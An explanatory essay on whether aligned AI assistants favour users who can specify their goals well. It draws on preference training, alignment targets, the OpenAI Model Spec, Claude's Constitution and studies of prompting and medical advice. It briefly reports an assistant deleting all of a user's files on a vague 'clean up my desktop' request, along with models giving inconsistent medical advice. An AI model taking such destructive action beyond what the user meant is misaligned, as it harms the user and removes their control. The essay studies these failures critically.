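# Do aligned assistants serve people who can specify their goals better than everyone else?

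## The question, and what an assistant is trained to serve

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that developers have trained to carry out requests in ordinary language. The user's words are usually the assistant's best evidence of what the user wants, so the result may depend on how well the user expresses it. Some people do this much better than others. If those people also tend to have more education or money, an assistant that treats every request alike could still leave the less advantaged further behind. The question belongs partly to AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims people have for them, and partly to older research on digital divides, the differences in who gains from new technology.

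Two hypothetical tenants, Ruth and Colin, each have a damp bedroom and need the same letter to their landlord. Ruth tells her assistant that black mould appeared on the outside wall in November, gives the two dates she reported it by phone, and says she rents in Leeds. She asks for a letter requesting an inspection within fourteen days under the landlord's duty to repair, and wants it firm but courteous because a court may one day read it. Colin types "write to my landlord about the damp". Both get a fluent letter within seconds. Ruth can send hers, but Colin's has no dates and may not ask for anything in particular, and he may not know that either omission matters.

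A *specification* is everything a user tells an assistant about the result they want, including the goal, facts, constraints and standards. *Specification skill* is the ability to give an assistant what it needs to produce that result. Colin has made an *underspecified request*, one that leaves out something the assistant needs for a good result. He may be in a hurry, or may not know that in some places a landlord's duty to repair begins only when the tenant gives notice, so his request does not show that he is less intelligent than Ruth or a worse judge of letters.

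### What preference training rewards

A language model is first trained to predict text. Given Colin's sentence, it might continue with another like it, or with a forum thread about mould. Developers turn the model into an assistant by training it on example conversations and then using *preference training*, which adjusts it towards answers that human or AI raters prefer. In the classic method, a rater sees a request *x* and two answers, *a* and *b*, and picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to give each answer a score *r*, so that the probability of the rater choosing *a* over *b* is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x,a) − r(x,b))). Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches one as *a*'s score rises further above *b*'s. The developer then trains the assistant to give answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for moving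 too far from the model it started as. Some newer methods leave out the reward model and train the assistant directly on the pairs of answers.

Raters score a reply against the request as the user wrote it. A rater who reads "write to my landlord about the damp" cannot see Colin's wall or his tenancy agreement, so they reward the letter that would suit the tenant they imagine. When the rater judges a single turn, a reply that only asks Colin for dates will also tend to lose to a letter that looks finished.

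### Six things an assistant could align with

Calling an assistant aligned means little unless we know what it is aligned with. The philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguished six candidates in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020): instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. They differ in how much Colin has to explain.

An assistant aligned with instructions does what the user tells it to do. If it takes Colin's request literally, it can write any letter that mentions damp, including one that describes the wall and asks for nothing. The user has to specify everything, so Ruth's advantage is largest with this kind of assistant. Hardly anyone defends this target without qualification. Gabriel found a relatively clear consensus among technical researchers against following instructions in an extremely literal way.

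Expressed intentions are what the user means by the instruction. People who write to a landlord about damp nearly always want it repaired, so an assistant trained to serve expressed intentions can add a request for repairs, a date for a reply and a civil tone without being asked. That removes much of Ruth's advantage, but the assistant still can't tell from Colin's sentence when the mould appeared or whether he has complained before. Gabriel also noted that users sometimes haven't formed an intention for a situation, and that a clearly expressed intention can still be a mistake. Colin might fully intend to announce that he is withholding rent, even though in many places he could lose his tenancy as a result.

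An assistant trained to serve revealed preferences infers what the user wants from their behaviour. If it had a record of the letters Colin had written and the drafts he had accepted, he would need to tell it very little. *Position: Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024) restates three objections to this approach: people prefer things that harm them, they have preferences about how others should behave, and their preferences adapt to their circumstances, which makes those preferences a poor guide to what they want or deserve. The third objection matters most for inequality. A tenant who has lived for years in bad housing may have learned to write apologetically and expect little, and an assistant that learned from his past behaviour would write him a meek letter. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), which Gabriel also co-wrote, describes an emerging consensus that revealed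 preferences are not enough. It also observes that, in practice, efforts to align language models still rely heavily on preferences.

Informed preferences are those the user would have if they were rational and knew the relevant facts. An assistant trained to serve these preferences would help Colin a good deal, because he would no longer have to know what a strong letter contains. An informed Colin would want the letter to include the date of his first complaint, and probably photographs. He would still have to supply the date, but the assistant would have a reason to ask for it. It is hard to work out what an informed Colin would want, because the developers can observe only the actual one. *Position* notes that they would have to apply a corrective filter to the preferences they see. The filter would reflect somebody's opinion of what well-informed tenants care about.

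A user's interests are what is objectively best for them. If the landlord has a history of ending tenancies after complaints, the best response may be a housing adviser's telephone number rather than a letter. An assistant that serves Colin's interests needs him to specify even less, but it also gives him less say.

Values, finally, are what the assistant morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it. The landlord's interests now count too, and an assistant with this target would decline to invent a hospital visit for Ruth however precisely she specified one. *Position* reports that Gabriel considers values the best target currently available. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) replies that his definition is too vague to put into practice, and defines values more narrowly as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely instrumental.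 An advantage of the narrower definition is that one can ask people about their values by having them describe choices they based on them. But even a perfect account of Colin's values would not include the date he first reported the mould.

So a more ambitious target can relieve the user of stating goals and standards, but the assistant still needs the facts. It can get them from the user, from stored context or by asking a *clarifying question*, a question meant to obtain missing information before or during the task. The drawback is that the assistant or its developer makes the decisions Colin no longer has to make.

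### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models to do

Both companies whose assistants opened this discussion want their models to do more than follow instructions. OpenAI publicly describes how it wants its models to behave in the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company wrote that models increasingly need to understand human intentions and values as well as interpret the specific instructions they receive. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values around which OpenAI reorganised the document. The first is faithfulness to human intent, which the company calls the foundation of its approach.

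In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the spec's central passage on interpretation. According to the passage, a model that follows only the wording of its instructions wastes its abilities where they would help most, in situations nobody foresaw when giving the instructions. A model that privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces the user's judgement with its own and risks paternalism. OpenAI instead wants the model to consider how the user might respond to relevant information or overlooked consequences, and to raise these where appropriate. For example, if a user might, on reflection, regret sending an angry email, the model may help them reflect, but it may not treat its forecast of the outcome as a choice they have already made. In Gabriel's vocabulary, the model can raise the user's informed preference, but it must still follow their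 expressed intention.

OpenAI has also explained why it does not adopt the most ambitious targets. *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) argues that training models to choose which instructions to obey, based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, would have the company ruling on morality at a very broad level.

For ambiguous requests, Mowshowitz summarises the rule as following both the letter and the spirit, covering all the plausible readings where possible, and seeking clarification or offering a safer alternative where needed. The model should also check when it expects the person might not endorse the request on reflection. For Colin, this could mean a draft with blanks for the dates and one question about earlier complaints, or a finished letter with a note underneath. Mowshowitz's main complaint about the revision is that many of its new examples have overdetermined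 answers and so give little help with hard cases. Colin's request is not dramatically hard, but it has several defensible responses, which would leave him with letters of quite different value.

Context can supply some of what a user leaves out. The revised Spec has new guidance on using earlier conversations and memories as evidence of what people intend. Loupia (2026) describes one of its cases in *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*. A user confides a pregnancy in one conversation and in another asks for a message to colleagues about changing restaurants. ChatGPT should leave the pregnancy out of the message. Few people would think to ask for this, and the guidance gives users who don't ask the same protection as those who do.

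Other parts of the revision may give practised users back an advantage. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that OpenAI removed most of its detailed rules on style so that style can follow users' preferences more closely. This helps someone who knows what register a legal letter calls for and asks for it, while Colin, who has probably never thought about it, gets whatever the model infers. Users can also explicitly override many of the Spec's defaults, which is more useful to people who know they can.

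An earlier version is more concrete about when to ask. OpenAI (2025) gave the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". OpenAI classed this as a misaligned goal rather than an execution error, and told the assistant to work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. Mowshowitz notes that the 2026 version groups both as failures that originate with the model, and he would have preferred to keep them separate. The distinction is useful for studying specification, because asking a question beforehand can prevent a misunderstanding but can't keep a command from being carried out badly.

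Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) covers the same ground. Anthropic uses it in training and treats it as the final authority on how it wants Claude to behave. Claude should read instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, attend to underlying goals and unstated standards, respect people's right to decide matters within their own purview, and care about their long-term well-being. Anthropic acknowledges that stopping to wait for a person can lose a lot of time on long autonomous tasks. It asks Claude to find a way to pose the question, or to make its choices clear and reversible, and to keep working in the meantime. It thinks a pause is most likely to be worth the delay when Claude is about to take a destructive action.

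Both companies therefore largely leave it to the model to judge whether to ask, and both describe how their models are meant to behave. Cornelißen quotes OpenAI as saying that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". A published rule that a model should notice unstated standards is therefore weak evidence that the model noticed Colin's.

### Why no request is complete

Economists who study contracts have good reasons to doubt that the problem would go away if people wrote fuller requests. A complete contract would state what each party must do in every circumstance that could affect the deal, and real contracts never come close. The parties cannot foresee every circumstance. Some that they do foresee are too unlikely to justify drafting a clause, and others they could observe but never prove to a court. Sometimes a party deliberately leaves a point out because raising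 it would reveal private information.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, applied this analysis to AI. They compared a contract with a reward function, the numerical objective that a designer gives an AI system. Both give the right incentives only in the circumstances their writers had in mind. In one example, a designer rewards a robot for carrying boxes across a room but doesn't mention the vase in its path, and the robot knocks it over. A human employee given the same instructions would walk around the vase. The employee's contract is no more complete than the robot's reward, but law, custom and ordinary social sense fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that alignment researchers should work on giving AI systems access to these same sources, because even a very long objective can't cover every circumstance.

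A request to an assistant is incomplete for much the same reasons. Let *p* be the chance that the assistant guesses a detail wrongly if the user omits it, *v* the loss if it does, and *c* the effort of thinking of the detail and putting it into words. A sensible user states the detail when *p* × *v* is greater than *c*. For the tone of a letter to a landlord, *p* is low, and even Ruth could have left it out. For the date of the first complaint, *p* is close to one because the assistant has nothing to guess from, and a wrong guess could lose the whole case.

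Users who are skilled at specifying their goals have a lower *c*, because they find the words quickly, and they also have a better idea of *p* and *v*. If Colin does not know that notice matters, he will estimate the loss from omitting the date at about zero and reasonably leave it out. Telling him to write more would not help much, because he might add more about the smell instead. A better assistant could help him by guessing more details correctly, which would lower *p* for those details and make the difference in *c* between the two tenants matter less.

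However, guessing favors people in common situations. Courts often fill a gap in a contract with the term that most parties in that position would have chosen, and preference training does something similar with the answer that most raters liked. A lodger who lives with their landlord, or a tenant in a country the raters seldom thought about, has to correct more of the assistant's guesses, and so needs to be better at specifying their goals to get the same result.

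Colin can change his request as often as he likes, whereas changing a signed contract takes the other side's consent. Seeing a draft may also remind him of what he forgot. If he notices that the letter has no dates and adds them, his incomplete first message does little harm. But he may not notice, because a polished letter looks finished.

### The argument in five premises

The claim that aligned assistants favour people who can specify their goals, and so widen existing inequalities, rests on five premises:

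1. People differ in specification skill.
2. Better specifiers get better results from the same assistant.
3. The skill is commoner among people who are already advantaged.
4. The assisted gap exceeds the baseline gap.
5. Assistants as developers now train them will not correct this.

The *baseline gap* is the difference in results between two groups when neither has an assistant. The *assisted gap* is the difference between the same groups when both use the same assistant. Keeping the assistant the same excludes a separate problem, that some people can pay for a better model and others have no access to any. The baseline should include whatever help people would use without an assistant. Ruth might write her own letter or pay a solicitor, while Colin might copy a template, ask a cousin or do nothing.

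The first three premises support the limited conclusion that advantaged users will, on average, do better with the same assistant. How much better depends on how closely skill follows advantage. Suppose that 60 per cent of an advantaged group and 40 per cent of a disadvantaged one are skilled at specifying their goals, and that in both groups this skill raises the quality of a letter by two points on a ten-point scale. Differences in skill then account for 0.2 × 2, or 0.4 points, of the gap between the groups. A large effect of skill on results can therefore produce only a modest gap between rich and poor if skill is weakly correlated with income.

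Premise 4 does not follow from the first three, because they describe only the world with the assistant, while premise 4 compares that world with one without it. Suppose *A* is the advantaged group's average result and *D* is the disadvantaged group's, with subscript 0 for no assistant and 1 for the same assistant. The gap is A₀ − D₀ without the assistant and A₁ − D₁ with it. It therefore changes by (A₁ − A₀) − (D₁ − D₀), which is the advantaged group's gain minus the disadvantaged group's gain. The gap widens only if the advantaged group gains more, and finishing ahead is not enough. Some invented scores for letters, out of ten, illustrate this.

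| Situation | Advantaged group | Disadvantaged group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Assistant, case one | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Assistant, case two | 9 | 4 | 5 |

The first three premises can be true in both of the cases with an assistant. In each, the advantaged group contains more people who are skilled at specifying their goals, and it gets better letters. But the assistant widens the gap only in case two. In case one, the gap halves.

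An assistant could narrow or widen the gap between people who can specify their goals well and people who can't, because it has two effects. It supplies skills such as drafting, spelling and a working knowledge of official letters, which help most when the user lacks them. It also produces better work from a good brief, which favors people who can write one. Which effect is stronger presumably varies with the task, and researchers have found both narrowing and widening. A claim that the gap widened also needs to specify the scale, because the difference in points and the ratio can move in opposite directions. If scores rise from 4 and 2 to 5.5 and 3, the difference grows from 2 to 2.5 points while the ratio falls from 2 to about 1.8.

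Premise 5 is the most likely to go out of date, because it concerns current training, which developers constantly revise. OpenAI and Anthropic already reject it on paper, since a model that fully followed their published rules would infer Colin's goal, apply the standards he never mentioned and ask for the dates. The premise holds to the extent that training rewards something else or that models fall short of the rules. If an assistant asked Colin when the mould appeared and whether he had reported it, his letter would improve and Ruth's would stay the same, because she had already answered both questions.

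## Four abilities that make up specifying well

Hardly anyone would deny premise 1, that people differ in specification skill. Specifying well takes at least four abilities, and a better assistant could make up for differences in some of them but not in others. *Wording* is putting a request into language that the assistant interprets correctly. *Knowing which facts matter* is being able to tell which details of a situation would change the right answer. *Knowing what one wants* is having a goal and standards definite enough to state. *Judging and correcting* is seeing what is wrong with an answer and saying what would fix it.

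People often have one of these abilities and lack another. An articulate patient can describe her headaches clearly but leave out that they began when she changed her contraceptive pill, because she doesn't know a doctor would ask. An engineer who writes badly can send three misspelt fragments that contain every load and dimension. A best man may write well and know every story about the groom, yet not know whether he wants a funny speech until he has read one. A shopkeeper can ask a sensible question about falling sales, get ten suggestions, and act on the one that drives customers away.

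Skill at wording makes details easier to state, and knowing which facts matter helps a user see how leaving one out could hurt the result. Neither ability helps someone who has not yet decided what they want.

There is some direct evidence that writing skill and subject knowledge are separate abilities. In *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026) gave 100 students in Zurich an essay to write and tests of computer science and general reasoning. The students also did three "vibe coding" tasks, in which they described a small application to a language model and refined it without ever seeing the code. Essay marks and computer science scores were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.13, not significant), but both predicted better applications, with correlations of 0.29 for writing and 0.39 for computer science. After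 the researchers controlled for general reasoning, the correlation for computer science was still significant at 0.28, while the one for writing fell to 0.19 and was no longer significant. Those two figures are close, however, and because every participant had advanced English, the study provides little evidence about people who struggle to write. Practice did not obviously help either, since the students who used language models most tended to build slightly worse applications.

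### Wording

With older models, phrasing could greatly affect performance. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reports that the gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, which Meta released in 2023, reached 45 percentage points, and that the model scored only 9 per cent with the worst prompt.

Jin, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Privilege in Large Language Models*, measured how much wording alone affects a recent model. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rewrite multiple-choice medical exam questions from the MedQA collection as someone with limited health and digital literacy might put them, as an ordinary adult might, and as an educated person without medical training might. The rewrites could change vocabulary and sentence structure but not the clinical facts or the answer choices. Another version, meant to imitate a prompt engineer, kept the exam's wording and put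 instructions to reason systematically in front of it. A smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, then answered every version. Afterwards the researchers added a step in which a language model rewrote the request before it went to GPT-5.4-mini.

| Version of the question | Accuracy | Accuracy with the rewriting step |
|---|---|---|
| Low-literacy wording | 82.4% | 83.4% |
| Original exam wording | 82.6% | not tested |
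| Everyday wording | 82.7% | 83.8% |
| Educated wording | 82.9% | 83.6% |
| Expert prompting | 83.4% | 83.9% |

The largest gap before rewriting is one percentage point (95 per cent confidence interval 0.1 to 1.9), and it is the only one of the ten pairwise differences that is statistically significant. Ten independent comparisons would produce at least one false positive about 40 per cent of the time. These ten overlap, but one significant result among them is still weak evidence. Jin and colleagues describe accuracy as rising steadily with the sophistication of the prompt, but the exam's own wording, which is the most technical, scored second lowest. The version that scored highest had an extra instruction, which is different from better phrasing.

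The rewriting step, which the researchers call the Prompt Equity Transformer, turned "3 HIV medicines" into "three-drug antiretroviral regimen" and sorted rambling case histories under headings such as current medications. It raised accuracy for every group and halved the gap between low-literacy wording and expert prompting, from 1.0 to 0.5 points. No difference between groups was significant afterwards, but this does not prove they were equal, since a 0.5-point gap between low-literacy and educated wording had not been significant before the rewriting either. With rewriting, the low-literacy questions scored as high as expert prompting had without it.

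GPT-5.5 invented the experiment's users, and Jin and colleagues warn that their figures compare synthetic styles and do not measure what real people experience. They tested one model on one set of questions. They also gave the model the answer choices, whereas a patient at home has no list of possible diagnoses to send. The most important limit is that the experiment holds the facts fixed. This isolates the effect of wording, but it also prevents users from leaving something out, which seems to be the mistake a real patient with low health literacy is most likely to make.

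*Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), from the Wharton School, tested tricks that prompting guides recommend. The researchers gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini 198 PhD-level science questions, asking each question a hundred times with each phrasing. Some versions began "Please answer the following question" and others "I order you to answer the following question". The choice changed GPT-4o's accuracy on single questions by as much as 63 percentage points, but some questions favoured politeness and others commands, and the difference disappeared across the whole set. This sensitivity affects everybody but gives skilled users little advantage, because they would have to know beforehand which phrasing would work. Instructions about the format of the answer had a more consistent effect. Without them, the share of questions that GPT-4o answered correctly all hundred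 times fell by almost nine percentage points, though the share it answered correctly more than half the time hardly changed.

Later reports in the series also found little benefit from prompting tricks, according to the summaries in Wharton Generative AI Labs' *Research and Insights*. Asking a model to think step by step gave modest average gains in models without built-in reasoning, but made their answers more variable. Reasoning models gained only marginally and took 20 to 80 per cent longer. Threatening a model or offering it a tip made no significant difference on hard benchmarks. Telling it to act as a world-class expert did not reliably improve accuracy, and the lab advises people to write task-specific instructions instead. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) tested one elaborate prompt across three levels of model capability and found that its effect reversed, so a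 user who had learned the technique on one model could do worse by using it on the next.

Some evidence suggests that wording still matters. *Brittlebench* (2026) changed the surface form of benchmark questions and found that Claude Opus 4.5 lost about as much accuracy as open-weight models did when words changed or extra context appeared. If those changes resemble the slips of hurried or less literate writers, such people still get less accurate answers because of their wording. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) also concludes that models remain sensitive to phrasing, though in a different form. Dictation may be a practical example. In *Say What?* (2026), beginning programmers who spoke their first request and sent it unedited had about half the odds of immediate success that typists had on two of three problems. Students who edited the transcript did not differ significantly from typists, but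 the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a similar disadvantage.

Stronger models seem to have made wording matter less. The 45 points for Llama 2 and the one point for GPT-5.4-mini aren't directly comparable, because the first is the gap between the best and worst of many prompts and the second is the gap between averages for whole styles. But the Wharton results also indicate that a user gains little from standard tricks once the request contains what the model needs.

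### Knowing which facts matter

Beginning programmers' requests are a good way to test whether wording or facts matter more, because anyone can run the resulting program to see whether it works. In *Substance Beats Style*, Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,749 requests from 80 students who had each taken one programming course. The students saw a function's name, its inputs and a few examples of correct output, and described in English what the function should do. An early OpenAI coding model then wrote the program from the description. One student, whose task was to total a grocery bill with tax, described the arithmetic correctly, but the program failed. The student's second description added that the total should have two decimal places, and the program passed.

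To test the effect of wording, the researchers replaced the students' terms for 12 programming concepts with alternatives and ran the altered requests through two versions of Llama 3.1. Replacing a beginner's term with the standard one hardly ever helped. Some substitutions made the results worse, mostly when they changed the meaning, as when "print" replaced "return". To test the effect of missing facts, the researchers listed the pieces of information that each task required, usually between three and six. Students' final requests succeeded 86 per cent of the time when they contained every piece and 40 per cent of the time when at least one was missing.

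The finding about facts is a correlation, unlike the finding about wording, which comes from an experiment. Students who included everything may also have understood the task better or had an easier one. Still, the 46-point difference is far larger than any difference in the vocabulary experiment.

A larger study has since found the same weakness in students using a chat assistant. Pădurean, Blake and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Student Perceptions, Mistakes, and Debugging Approaches*, studied more than 900 engineering students in Auckland who used GPT-4o mini in 2024 to solve problems presented as pictures of inputs and outputs. The researchers categorised the mistakes in 1,286 first requests that had failed. Most of the common mistakes were omissions. Depending on the problem, between 63 and 94 per cent of these requests left out the type of value the function should return. The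 count of omissions includes some details that the automatic checker did not need, such as the names of inputs, so it overstates how many omissions caused a request to fail.

The students could also continue the conversation, which helped greatly. Of the 920 who attempted the three easier problems, 887 solved all of them. The number of mistakes in a failed first request barely predicted how many more messages the student sent, with correlations no higher than 0.19. An omission may therefore do little harm when the user quickly learns that something is wrong, as these students did whenever they ran the code against the tests.

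Experience does not entirely solve the problem. *Prompt Coach* (2026) assessed requests by 15 professional software developers. Like the articulate patient, the developers expressed their intent clearly but tended to leave out information, in their case constraints, unusual cases and context.

*More Than a Score* (Zi, Menon and Guha, 2025) gave coding models descriptions of the same tasks at many levels of detail and found that larger models needed less detail to reach a given score. Qwen2.5-Coder, a 14-billion-parameter model, solved 28 per cent of simple Python problems with only the function's name and inputs, 80 per cent with a summary of up to 50 words and 86 per cent with up to 100. On harder problems in parallel programming, it solved 48 per cent with no description and 80 per cent with up to 200 words, and it needed the fullest description to reach 97 per cent.

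The 97 per cent is partly a product of the method, since Zi and colleagues wrote the fullest descriptions with access to the solutions and revised them until this same model could usually solve the problems. These descriptions also explained how to do the task, not only what result to produce. Still, the trend fits the earlier analysis of incomplete requests. Stronger models reduce the need to state conventional details, such as rounding a bill to two decimal places, but not private ones, such as when Colin first telephoned his landlord.

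### Is domain knowledge the real barrier?

The World Bank economist Michael Lokshin (2026) argues in *It was never the keyboard* that domain knowledge, not digital skill, determines who can use AI productively. He says careful phrasing brought better results in 2023, but that advantage is fading because models now infer what people mean and ask clarifying questions. In his view, the advantage that remains is the user's ability to steer the conversation. He imagines someone who knows nothing about astropaleontology but has to write a paper on it, and who asks an expert colleague whether there are dinosaurs on Jupiter. The colleague says no, and the conversation stalls. A planetary scientist would ask the same colleague how well a telescope can detect methane on distant planets, and each answer would suggest another question.

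Lokshin acknowledges that less skilled workers gained most from AI in several studies, but argues that those studies covered structured tasks such as customer service, which firms will probably automate. He concludes that training in prompting loses its value with each new model, and that money would do more good helping people build expertise through stable careers, mentoring and early education.

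The small effect of wording in the medical experiment supports the first part of this argument. The analogy with the colleague is weaker, because a helpful expert would say that there are no dinosaurs on Jupiter and then explain what people who look for ancient life beyond Earth actually study. If models already ask when they are unsure, as Lokshin believes, Colin's ignorance of housing law is a serious barrier only when the assistant waits for him to raise the right point, and developers can change that behavior.

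Lokshin's main evidence is a trial in Kenya that does not quite support his conclusion. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) studied 640 entrepreneurs and gave a randomly chosen group access to an AI business adviser built on GPT-4. The published version reports no detectable effect on average. Owners whose businesses were already struggling did nearly 10 per cent worse with the assistant, while those whose businesses were doing well may have gained over 15 per cent. Lokshin says the results differed because struggling owners did not know enough to ask specific questions, but the researchers found that neither the questions nor the advice appeared to explain the difference. It seemed to depend on which advice the owners followed.

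This is the best reply to Lokshin, though it answers only part of his case. He describes expertise as the ability to direct an assistant's output and evaluate it. The trial gives little evidence that struggling owners directed the assistant badly, but it fits well with the idea that they evaluated its advice badly. Teaching them to ask better questions might have helped them very little.

### Knowing what one wants

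So far the user has had a goal and failed to convey it, but people often find out what they want only when they see a draft. In *DiscoverLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain this with older research on design and writing, which found that people come to understand a problem by trying out solutions. They describe a user who asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson and dislikes the result but can't say why. When the assistant asks what tone would be better, the user can't answer. The next version is too emotional and the one after it too distant. Several turns later the user realises that the essay should be emotionally restrained but personally revealing. They couldn't have said this at the start, however skilled they were at wording requests.

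Kim and colleagues formalise this idea. Let *I*ₜ be the set of requirements that the user can state at turn *t*, and *R*(*I*ₜ) the more specific requirements that the user has not yet formed but would adopt on seeing them. If the assistant's reply names or shows something in *R*(*I*ₜ), the user recognises it and it joins *I*ₜ₊₁. Otherwise the set stays the same. For example, someone who asks for a poem with an animal in it may read one about a dog and realise that they want the animal to be a pet. They cannot yet answer the question "what type of pet?", because the answer is not in the set, but a verse about a cat might show them the answer.

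Reacting to a suggestion is also easier than composing a request. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) compared two assistants for people who were vaguely dissatisfied with their content feeds. The first waited for the user to write, while the second opened with an observation, such as that food and fashion made up 75 per cent of the feed. People with the second assistant typed a twelfth as many characters and explored nearly twice as many categories, while half of those with the first never opened the chat. The second assistant had data on each person's behaviour, so a generic offer of help would probably not have worked as well.

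So an assistant should treat an unformed want differently from a missing fact. It can ask Colin for the date of his telephone call, because the date exists and he may remember it. If he has never considered how firm he wants to be, the assistant would do better to show him two letters.

The account is plausible, but the direct evidence for it is modest. In simulated conversations, one model instructed to help users discover their goals mostly asked clarifying questions and uncovered fewer goals than it did without the instruction. But by design, the simulated users could not answer questions about goals they had not yet formed. The study's 75 human participants provide better evidence. Only four of their conversations contained a real reversal of preference, which suggests that people mostly refine what they want as they go and seldom abandon it. The trained assistant had a slight advantage,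 with 84 per cent of its users rating the interaction at least eight out of ten, compared with 80 per cent for the ordinary model. In groups of about 25 people, that is a difference of one person.

There is no good evidence yet on whether stronger models make this ability matter less. They can produce drafts quickly, so finding out what one wants takes less time than it did when each draft took an afternoon. But the improvements in Kim and colleagues' study came from training small models differently, so they are not evidence about capability. Some participants found the options "a bit standardised", and users cannot recognise a preference that none of the options shows. Kim and colleagues also warn that people find it hard to move away from a complete, polished result, so Colin might read a meek letter and decide that meek was what he meant. *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026) therefore proposes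 that assistants show rough drafts, such as an outline, before they start the full task. The longer an assistant works before showing anything, the longer it takes a user to discover the goal this way.

### Judging and correcting the answer

The Kenyan entrepreneurs are the clearest case of people who could ask but had trouble judging the answers. In *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (2026), Otis and colleagues attribute the losses to generic or misleading advice that weaker performers followed because they lacked the judgment to filter it out. Some owners may instead have recognised the best suggestion but been unable to afford it, since good advice may cost money to carry out and a struggling business has less to spend. The comparison also groups people by past business performance, which is at best a rough measure of judgment.

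People can know that an answer is bad without knowing how to correct it. The beginners whom Lucchetti and colleagues studied knew from the tests that their programs had failed, but many kept changing a request and getting a wrong result they had already seen. Students who fell into such a loop eventually succeeded 30 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for those who did not. In loops of more than three steps, the figure was 14 per cent. These requests were nearly always missing information, but three quarters of the changes only reworked what was already there, apparently because the students thought the problem was the wording. Most students who escaped a loop did so by adding new information or more detail to what they had already included.

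Pădurean and colleagues found a more sensible pattern in the Auckland students, who mostly said they had clarified their intent or gone back to the picture of the problem. Fewer reported tracing the generated code or examining the failed tests. Clarifying intent and rechecking the picture may be enough for small exercises with the correct answer on the screen. Colin has no such picture to check his letter against, and he won't know it has failed until the landlord ignores it.

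It is unclear whether judgment will matter less as models improve. A model that makes fewer mistakes leaves fewer for the user to catch, and the Kenyan adviser ran on GPT-4, which much stronger models have since replaced. In programming, an assistant can do part of the judging by running the tests itself. Lokshin expects judgment to become more valuable as AI spreads, but the trial of a single older model cannot confirm that forecast. His case is strongest where the right choice depends on circumstances that the assistant has no information about. A better model might give the shopkeeper ten sound suggestions instead of nine, but she would still have to work out which suited her customers and her rent.

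## How much results differ between users of the same assistant

Beginning programmers got working code far more often when their requests contained every fact the model needed. This supports premise 2, that people who specify their goals better get better results from the same assistant. Evidence from medical advice, chat logs and two experiments on studying and reasoning mostly supports it too, but doesn't reliably show how large the difference is. A good test would be hard to run because researchers would have to give people the same task and the same assistant, measure their skill separately, and judge the results by a standard that doesn't depend on how the conversation looks.

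### Where medical advice gets lost

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026) reports a large randomised trial. In the autumn of 2024, the researchers gave 1,298 adults in the UK short descriptions of a patient and asked them to imagine being that patient at home. One patient was a student who got a sudden, severe headache during an evening at the cinema. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the best course of action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

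Three groups consulted a language model, and a fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the NHS website. The researchers also gave each model the full scenario directly, so one can check whether a diagnosis the model got right also appeared in the participant's answer.

| Share of cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
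| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model's replies in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The first loss, from about 95 per cent to about 69, occurred between the scenario and the model's replies. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each pairing of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed. In seven of those, the participant added symptoms later, either unprompted or in reply to the model's questions. One participant with a gallstones scenario never mentioned where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Participants had all the relevant facts in front of them, mixed with irrelevant ones, so the hard part was knowing which to pass on.

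Two participants given the headache scenario told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o advised that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The scenario described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, and sudden onset is its best-known warning sign. Bean and colleagues present the pair as an example of a model's inconsistency, since the two messages were otherwise very similar. The pair also illustrates premise 2. However, a model can answer the same message differently on different occasions, so a single pair can't prove that the missing detail caused the bad advice.

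The models' own errors caused some of the first loss. One model focused on the words "Saudi Arabia" in a message and wrote about those. Another gave a participant part of an American telephone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number.

The second loss was larger, from about 69 per cent to under 34.5, and has little to do with specification. The models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34 per cent were relevant. Participants named an average of 1.3, of which 39 per cent were relevant, so they chose only slightly better than if they had picked suggestions at random. Because their lists were shorter, they would have left out some relevant conditions however they chose. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, another randomised trial, people who first judged a case wrongly changed to the right answer only 37 per cent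 of the time after a symptom-checking app gave them correct advice. The fourth ability, judging and correcting an answer, may therefore account for more of the harm in medicine than the other three together.

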